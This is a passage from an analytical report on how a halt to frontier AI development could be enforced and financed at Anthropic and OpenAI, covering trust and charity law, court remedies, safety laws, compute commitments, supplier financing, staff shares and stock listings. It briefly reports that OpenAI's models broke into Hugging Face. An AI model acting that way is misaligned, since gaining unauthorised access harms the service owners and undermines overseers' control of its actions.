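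Most of the people with this right are also unlikely to want a halt, because the company, the founders and the large stockholders would all lose money if the Trust became more demanding. A trustee could sue passive colleagues. Outsiders may not learn of a breach because, as loops points out, the Trust does not have to make public filings.

The Trust has better prospects as a plaintiff in a dispute over who sits on the board. If it replaced a director to win a vote for a halt and management refused to recognise the new one, section 225 of Delaware's corporation law would let the Court of Chancery decide who validly holds the seat. The court often decides these cases within weeks or a few months. The same section covers a chief executive who will not accept dismissal. The judge would only have to read the charter and count votes, without forming any opinion about AI. But if only three directors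 wanted the halt, the court could not supply the fourth vote needed to pass it.

The trustees rely on Anthropic for resources, so they might have to ask it to fund a lawsuit against itself.

### What the attorneys general can enforce at OpenAI

Public officials have a role at OpenAI that they do not have at Anthropic, because OpenAI has a nonprofit. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so both states have authority over it.

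Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the state twice a year. Senior people from the company must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. The Foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
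- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's special stock;
- moving either organisation's headquarters out of California.

The 21 days begin only when the state has all the material facts, and the Foundation pays the reasonable cost of any experts the state hires to review them. This gives the state time to fight a plan to remove the Foundation's control, but it does not help with a launch, because launches are not on the list. A model could go from final tests to release between two quarterly meetings.

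If OpenAI broke the memorandum, the case would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum does not specify a penalty. A judge who finds a breach of contract can award money or order the party to do what it promised. An order makes more sense here because a dangerous launch might cause the state no financial loss that it could claim. The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so the state would sue the Foundation first and ask the judge to make it use its powers over the company.

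The state would have a strong case if the Safety and Security Committee had ordered a halt to a model's release and management had launched it anyway. The memorandum says the committee can halt a release, so the judge would have to decide only whether it had done so, without assessing the model's dangers. At either company, this is probably an outsider's best chance of getting a court to stop a release. A halt to training would be harder to enforce, because OpenAI could dispute whether the committee had the power to order it.

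The case would be much weaker if the committee had approved the launch. The state would then have to prove that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties to the charity, for instance by putting investors' profits first. A judge who agreed might order the directors to reconsider, or might remove some of them if the breach was serious, but neither order would directly stop the launch.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions is also hard to enforce. In the memorandum, OpenAI promises that the company's charter will contain this rule, and the charter does. Directors who ignored the rule would breach the charter, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise to California. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point because of the Hugging Face incident and other failures.

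California could go further and try to challenge the restructuring itself if it found that OpenAI had misled it. The state agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, and it waived none of its rights. But investors have since put a great deal of money into the new company, and a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring.

An attorney general can also agree to weaker terms. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But the law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify the agreement because its structure was making a stock market listing difficult.

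Anthropic faces no equivalent supervision, because it has always been a for-profit company and the Delaware statute behind its Trust covers trusts for noncharitable purposes. State officials can still sue it like any other business. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI over risks to its users despite having no role in supervising OpenAI's charity. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but a judge is very unlikely to dissolve one of the world's most valuable companies over a disputed launch.

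### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission as a private citizen. Donors usually lose the right to supervise a charity once they give it money, and the attorney general takes over. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust with agreed terms, and that Sam Altman and others had broken those terms by turning OpenAI into a business run for private gain.

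Musk asked the federal court in Oakland to block OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending. In March 2025 the judge refused, but offered an early trial on part of the case. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October with the states' consent. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, almost seven months later. If he had won, the court would have had to undo the completed restructuring.

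OpenAI's defences included the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Deadlines are a particular problem for people trying to enforce a mission, because a company can move away from its purpose over several years with no obvious date of breach. A plaintiff may have too little evidence to sue after the first worrying decision, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more.

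Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's structure and who profited from it, so even a victory would not have established a private right to stop a launch. The verdict does not prevent California or Delaware from suing, because neither was a party. The trial also made some useful evidence public, including Zico Kolter's testimony about delays the safety committee had requested.

People harmed by a model can sue without relying on any promise to halt. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Anthropic could face similar claims. Such cases may make a company more careful about its next model, but they begin after the harm has happened.

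### When Ben & Jerry's directors went to court

Ben & Jerry's is the closest precedent for a mission body suing its parent company. In 2022, Unilever transferred the brand's Israeli business against the wishes of Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The directors had Ben & Jerry's sue Unilever in federal court in New York, relying on the agreement under which Unilever had bought the company.

Ben & Jerry's directors asked for a preliminary injunction and lost within two months. The judge ruled that the harms they feared, such as customers misunderstanding what the brand stood for, were too speculative. The two sides settled that December, and the Israeli company kept the business. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by silencing the brand's political statements. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business, so the directors could no longer put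 pressure on Unilever.

In their 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter worry instead that a mission body which is hard to remove can hurt investors badly and still defeat its own purpose, so they favour a failsafe like Anthropic's. They put OpenAI's 2023 board, whose dismissal of Altman backfired, in the same category as Ben & Jerry's directors. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors are not "really constrained any more" than those of 2023.

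Their account of the costs is convincing, but the lawsuit suggests that such a body may also be too weak. Ben & Jerry's directors could start an expensive fight with Unilever, and nobody could easily dismiss them for it, but they could not get a judge to stop the transfer. Making the directors easier to remove would have spared Unilever's investors some losses, but it would not have helped them protect the mission.

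OpenAI's safety committee would have a better case than Ben & Jerry's directors did. Its power to halt a release is far more specific than a duty to protect a brand's social mission, and deaths from a biological weapon are plainly harm that money cannot repair. But federal courts require a plaintiff to show that such harm is likely, and the testers in the earlier example put the chance of disaster at only 1%. Delaware's courts may offer a way around this problem, because they often accept a clause in which the parties agree in advance that any breach would cause irreparable harm. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company may contain such a clause.

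### Fines for breaking a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the law as passed in 2025, a developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine.

The state would have less to prove than a stockholder, because it could compare the company's conduct with the framework without having to show that the directors were careless or disloyal. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, so the state could get evidence that a quarterly meeting would not provide.

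But the fine is tiny compared with the money at stake. In the earlier example, launching immediately instead of waiting six months brought in an extra $3 billion, or 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine. The law also does not expressly allow a judge to stop a release. The attorney general might seek such an order under California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, but the company would surely argue that the legislature had chosen fines instead.

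A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Not For Private Gain calls the framework that OpenAI wrote for this law a "watered-down version" of its main safety policy. The main policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, whereas the legal framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could therefore break that commitment, or its promise to stop development at the critical level, without violating the framework. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

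The coalition also records a claim that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if the state proved the claim, any fine would come long after the launch.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But a withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the company could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for its own research.

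### Making safety committees compulsory

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. They regard the special structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts of interest, and want legislation to address the problems that led the companies to create them.

A legally required committee would have some advantages over a voluntary one. A new chief executive could not persuade the board to abolish it, and a careful company would not be the only one bearing the burden. Stockholders could also point to a clear breach if a board had no committee at all.

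Delaware's courts already put some pressure on boards to set up safety committees. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The state's highest court let the case continue, partly because the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Directors of an AI company who had no system for learning about dangerous models could face a similar claim. If they had a reasonable system, the claim would be very hard to win, even if they responded badly to what they learned from it.

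A compulsory committee could have the same weakness. The board could appoint members who always agree with management, and the committee could then hold its required meetings and approve every launch. OpenAI already had a safety committee when its models broke into Hugging Face.

A Delaware rule might lead some companies to reincorporate in Nevada or Texas. A rule limited to start-ups would also miss Google, and perhaps Anthropic now that it is listed. Federal law avoided both problems in 2002 by requiring stock exchanges to refuse to list companies without an independent audit committee. Those committees can hire their own advisers at the company's expense, and a safety committee would need the same power in order to question the company's testers. Private companies such as OpenAI would need a separate rule.

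To make halts more likely, the law would have to let the committee block a launch without the full board's approval, and let a regulator go to court if management ignored the committee's decision. OpenAI's committee already has much of this through the restructuring agreements. Extending these powers to every frontier company would be a much bigger change than requiring each board to form a committee, and the companies would probably resist it much harder.

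## Money, computing contracts and staff as limits on a halt

A halt can fail even if no vote or lawsuit overturns it, because the company may run out of money before it finishes the safety work, or its staff and customers may go to a rival that hasn't halted. In 2023 OpenAI's directors reversed a decision that nobody had the power to overrule, because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic had to publish its accounts for its stock market listing, so outsiders can now estimate how long it could pay for a halt.

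### Computing bills that continue during a halt

Anthropic rents most of its computing power and signs the contracts years before it needs the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The total due by the end of 2030 is $451.6 billion, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

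According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, the final prospectus gives a smaller figure, about $417 billion, which covers only the minimum payments under agreements that Anthropic signed or amended between January and the start of June 2026. About half of the $900.9 billion is for leases that had not yet started on 30 September. Anthropic's table of commitments leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that it also expects to pay for Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031.

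The largest contracts differ in how easily Anthropic could leave them. The amounts below are Bercea's, and the terms come from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*:

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic could get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
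| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; also for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that they come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Stopping a training run therefore saves very little money.

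A short training halt might even help Anthropic's finances. In the third quarter of 2026, customer demand exceeded its long-term computing capacity, so it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. If chips freed from training could serve customers, Anthropic could buy less short-term computing.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or include a right to terminate. But only $4.3 billion of this falls due by September 2027, so escaping all of it would hardly help during a halt of less than a year. Many of the conditions also concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building, and Anthropic cannot cause that failure by halting.

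Anthropic could try to resell its computing capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that data-centre tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing. It is unclear whether Anthropic's contracts allow this, and the most likely buyers would be other AI developers. A company that halted because frontier AI was becoming too dangerous would then be renting its rivals computing power to continue developing it.

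Postponing payments would probably require the suppliers' consent, which some could more easily afford to give. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that the Amazon contract is worth about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue each year. The equivalent figures are 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent company and 63% for SpaceX. Nscale, a young data-centre company, has promised Anthropic capacity worth about 23 times its yearly revenue. It still has to raise money to build that capacity, and a customer asking to pay late would frighten its lenders.

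### Suppliers who lend money and own stock

Several suppliers have offered Anthropic financing that a halt could cut off. Google has promised up to $10 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months meets certain targets. The chipmaker AMD will buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips.

Amazon offers Anthropic up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, but accounts of the conditions differ. Zinner writes that each installment becomes available when Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report as tying the money to how much capacity Amazon delivers. If Cape Fear is right, Anthropic could stop training and still draw the money, as long as it kept accepting the capacity.

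The chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent as loan notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and that the interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic owed the full amount, a year at 9% would add $3.8 billion. Paying with notes would save Anthropic cash during a halt but leave it with a larger debt afterwards.

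Suppliers also own a good deal of Anthropic. Seven of them together bought $26 billion of its non-voting Class N stock on the day the listing closed: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic). Amazon, which was not part of that sale, held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, not counting some extra shares sold in the offering.

These holders cannot vote on who sits on Anthropic's board. If they sell their shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A stock, but the founders can outvote those shares too. Suppliers would have to apply any pressure through their contracts, and Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that anyone has used them for this purpose.

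A supplier that is also an owner has reasons both to oppose a halt and to help the company survive one. Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September. If a halt cut that value by 40%, Amazon would lose about $95 billion on paper, nearly as much as the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic must pay it over ten years. Amazon would therefore have good reason to argue against the halt but, if it went ahead, to postpone some bills rather than let Anthropic fail.

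SpaceX and Google build their own AI models, so they could gain customers from a halt at Anthropic. SpaceX can also end its contracts on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic halted for six months of safety work, a competitor might by then be using the chips Anthropic had planned to return to.

### Customers who can switch

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, which is seven weeks of revenue at October's sales rate.

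Customers who are free to leave may not all leave at once. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality for part of 2026, when OpenAI's looked impressive and users disliked several versions of Claude. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter, though by fewer dollars than in the second. Customers build products around a model and need time to test a replacement. A delay of a few weeks would probably slow Anthropic's growth somewhat but drive away few existing customers.

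A long halt is different because rivals would keep improving their models. After a year without a new model, Anthropic might be selling a clearly worse product than its competitors and having to keep cutting the price. Dario Amodei has said the company plans its computing around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But even in that forecast, Anthropic presumably keeps improving its models.

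### How long Anthropic could last

Suppose Anthropic had begun a halt on 1 October 2026 with the money from its listing already in the bank. A rough estimate of how long it could continue rests on these assumptions:

- **Cash.** Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the sale to suppliers after fees. That makes $249 billion.
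- **Computing.** It pays the $70.7 billion due in the first year. If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes that sum, another $380.9 billion falls due over the next 39 months, or about $117 billion a year. It buys nothing beyond its commitments.
- **Other costs.** In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs apart from computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were about $5.7 billion. That is $23 billion a year. Some of it is pay in shares, so the cash cost is lower.
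- **No help.** Anthropic draws no supplier financing or bank credit, sells no more stock, resells no capacity and gets no payments postponed. The estimate also leaves out tax and interest.

If Anthropic stopped training but kept selling existing models, its finances would depend on how much its customers kept buying. One case below keeps revenue at $81 billion a year, the rate at the end of October. Another assumes that revenue falls to half that in the first year and halves again in each later year.

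| Case | Cash after one year | Cash after two years | When the money runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales continue at $81 billion a year | $236 billion | $177 billion | After 2030 |
| Sales halve every year | $196 billion | $76 billion | After about 2 years 7 months |
| No sales at all | $155 billion | $15 billion | After about 2 years 1 month |

The bills will probably rise gradually rather than jump to $117 billion in the second year, so the money would last a little longer than the table shows. If Anthropic could resell half its capacity at half price, it would gain about six months in the no-sales case. Using all of Broadcom's notes would add three or four months.

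Cancelling the SpaceX contracts may not change the estimate, which already seems to include their cancellation. At full delivery the contracts cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. But after the other long-term contracts, the first-year total leaves room for only about $20 billion, which suggests that it stops counting SpaceX at the earliest date Anthropic could leave.

Money is hardly an obstacle to the milder degrees of halt. Three months with no revenue would cost about $23 billion, or 9% of the company's cash. Delaying one release would cost far less, since customers would go on paying for the older models. A pause in training like the one Amodei announced on 30 November would also cost far less. Directors who say that the company cannot afford such a delay would need to explain how they plan to use the rest of the cash.

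A company could perhaps afford to stop frontier development altogether for two or three years if its customers gradually left. That may be long enough to solve a specific safety problem, but it is less than the many years of slowdown that critics such as Lifland think necessary. A board would have to act well before the money ran out, because suppliers and lenders would see the cash falling and some might demand better terms a year before it ran out.

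The estimate shows how much Anthropic's contracts depend on growth. Even if the company kept every customer during a halt, sales of $81 billion a year would not cover its bills after the first year, because it would still be paying for expansion it had decided not to carry out.

### Staff paid in shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Many hold shares, and how much money they would lose in a halt depends partly on when they can sell. On the first trading day, current and former employees (excluding the founders) and some directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Bercea lists further releases of shares for sale in December, January and February, and more after the company reports its results. The last selling restrictions on most staff end by 17 May 2027.

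A halt before a share sale would hurt staff who are waiting to sell, as OpenAI's were in 2023. After the sale, many will have sold enough stock to worry less about the price and will find it easier to resign. An engineer who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to support a halt on principle, or to leave for a rival the same week because there is no frontier model left to work on.

Employees also receive shares over several years as part of their pay. Suppose an engineer is due to receive $4 million of stock over the next three years, and the price falls by 40%. A rival could offer to make up the $1.6 million loss and promise work on a new model. Anthropic could match the offer with more stock, at the expense of its other stockholders.

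Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. Few people would stay just to keep the stock, because it has no financial value, but the rule stops those who leave for a rival from voting on the Trust's designated director.

During a halt, a company needs only the staff who run and sell its existing models and the researchers who do the safety work. The most damaging departures would be those of people who can rebuild the halted model elsewhere, because the danger would move with them. Anthropic might lose a few hundred such people without going bankrupt, but the halt might then achieve very little.

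### What the stock market listing changed

The listing's most useful effect for a halt is that Anthropic does not have to return the money it raised. An investor who regrets paying $83 for a share can sell it to someone else but cannot ask Anthropic for a refund. The shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.91 the next day, but this 20% fall took no cash from the company.

The listing also freed some of the suppliers' money from conditions. Before the listing, Google had promised up to $20 billion on terms that included the revenue targets, and AMD had promised up to $5 billion as it delivered chips. At the closing, Google paid about $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion without waiting for those conditions to be met, so a halt can no longer put that $12.5 billion at risk.

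However, once a company is publicly traded, anyone can see within minutes how investors react to a halt. Employees can look up how much money the halt has cost them, and journalists can report a fall in the share price as a verdict on the board. A low share price also makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new stock, which would matter in the second or third year of a long halt.

Listed companies have to publish results every quarter, and Nasdaq expects them to disclose important news promptly. Stopping a major training run for six months would almost certainly count as important, though a two-week delay to a launch might not. The board of a listed company could therefore no longer stop for that long, settle the problem and resume before outsiders noticed. Disclosure exposes a halt to pressure, but it also makes it harder for managers to abandon one in secret.

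If testers find a serious fault just before a date on which employees may sell shares, disclosure rules generally bar those who know about it from trading until the company makes it public. Managers would then have a reason to announce the fault, even though doing so could lower the price their colleagues get for their shares.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money on shares they bought in the offering can sue for compensation if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If a halt pushed the shares 40% below the offering price, the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares would be down about $37 billion, which is the most they could recover. The halt alone would not entitle them to anything. They would have to show that Anthropic had misled them, for instance by leaving out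 a dangerous test result that it already had.

The weeks before a listing may be the hardest time for a company to halt, because it has not yet received the money. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The offering closed on 20 November, and Amodei announced the training delay ten days later. No public evidence shows that Anthropic waited for the cash, but a much longer halt announced on 10 November would have endangered a sale worth more than $100 billion.

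### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

On the first page of its October registration statement, Anthropic tells investors about the three-way balance that its directors must strike. A stockholder who later complained about a halt would have trouble claiming not to have been warned. Such warnings protect a company in court, so telling investors frankly what safety might cost makes a halt legally safer.

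Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic says that to meet its commitments it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline. A long halt would make the commitments harder to meet and slow growth further, and the three-way balance provides no money to pay suppliers.

Anthropic estimated that customers who had violated its usage policy provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. Fully enforcing the policy would therefore cost it significant revenue, though far less than a long halt would.

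In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic also warns investors that disputes like this could reduce its revenue. An official who wanted a withheld model might try to use the same law to overturn a halt, and it is uncertain how a court would rule.

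Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, this could weaken a later halt. Investors who lost heavily could argue that they expected a normal company and that nobody told them plainly how much Anthropic might give up.

### OpenAI's dependence on new money

OpenAI would find a long halt harder to finance than Anthropic would. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI was therefore spending about $20.9 billion a quarter. In the same quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion.

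OpenAI does not publish accounts as a listed company does, so the simplest estimate is how long each $100 billion of cash would last. This assumes that costs stay at the third-quarter level, because the computing bills continue, and that the adjusted loss is close to the cash OpenAI uses. If OpenAI stopped training but kept all its customers, it would use about $3.6 billion a month, and $100 billion would last a little over two years. If it also stopped selling, it would use about $7 billion a month, and $100 billion would last 14 months. Rising computing payments or falling sales would shorten both periods.

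AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras is partly cancellable. No public document states whether OpenAI can cancel the other $688 billion, so it may have more or less freedom to cancel than Anthropic.

A company that loses money even while growing has to keep raising money from investors. During a halt, OpenAI would be asking them to fund a business that had stopped making better models. Even without a vote on the board, they could end the halt by refusing to invest until OpenAI resumed. The restructuring agreements let the Safety and Security Committee stop a release regardless of what investors think, but they do not provide money to keep OpenAI running in the meantime.

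Microsoft could also continue some of the work if OpenAI halted. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Some of these terms may have changed since, but if they still hold, Microsoft could keep selling and building on OpenAI's existing technology during a halt. It is unclear whether Microsoft could release a model that the committee had held back, since the committee has authority over OpenAI, not Microsoft.

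A listing would give OpenAI money that investors could not take back. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that the listing was expected in 2027. Until then, OpenAI's leaders have a strong reason to avoid any halt that might lower the share price or deter buyers. If the listing raised as much as Anthropic's, about $117 billion, OpenAI could then cover losses at its third-quarter rate for more than two and a half years.
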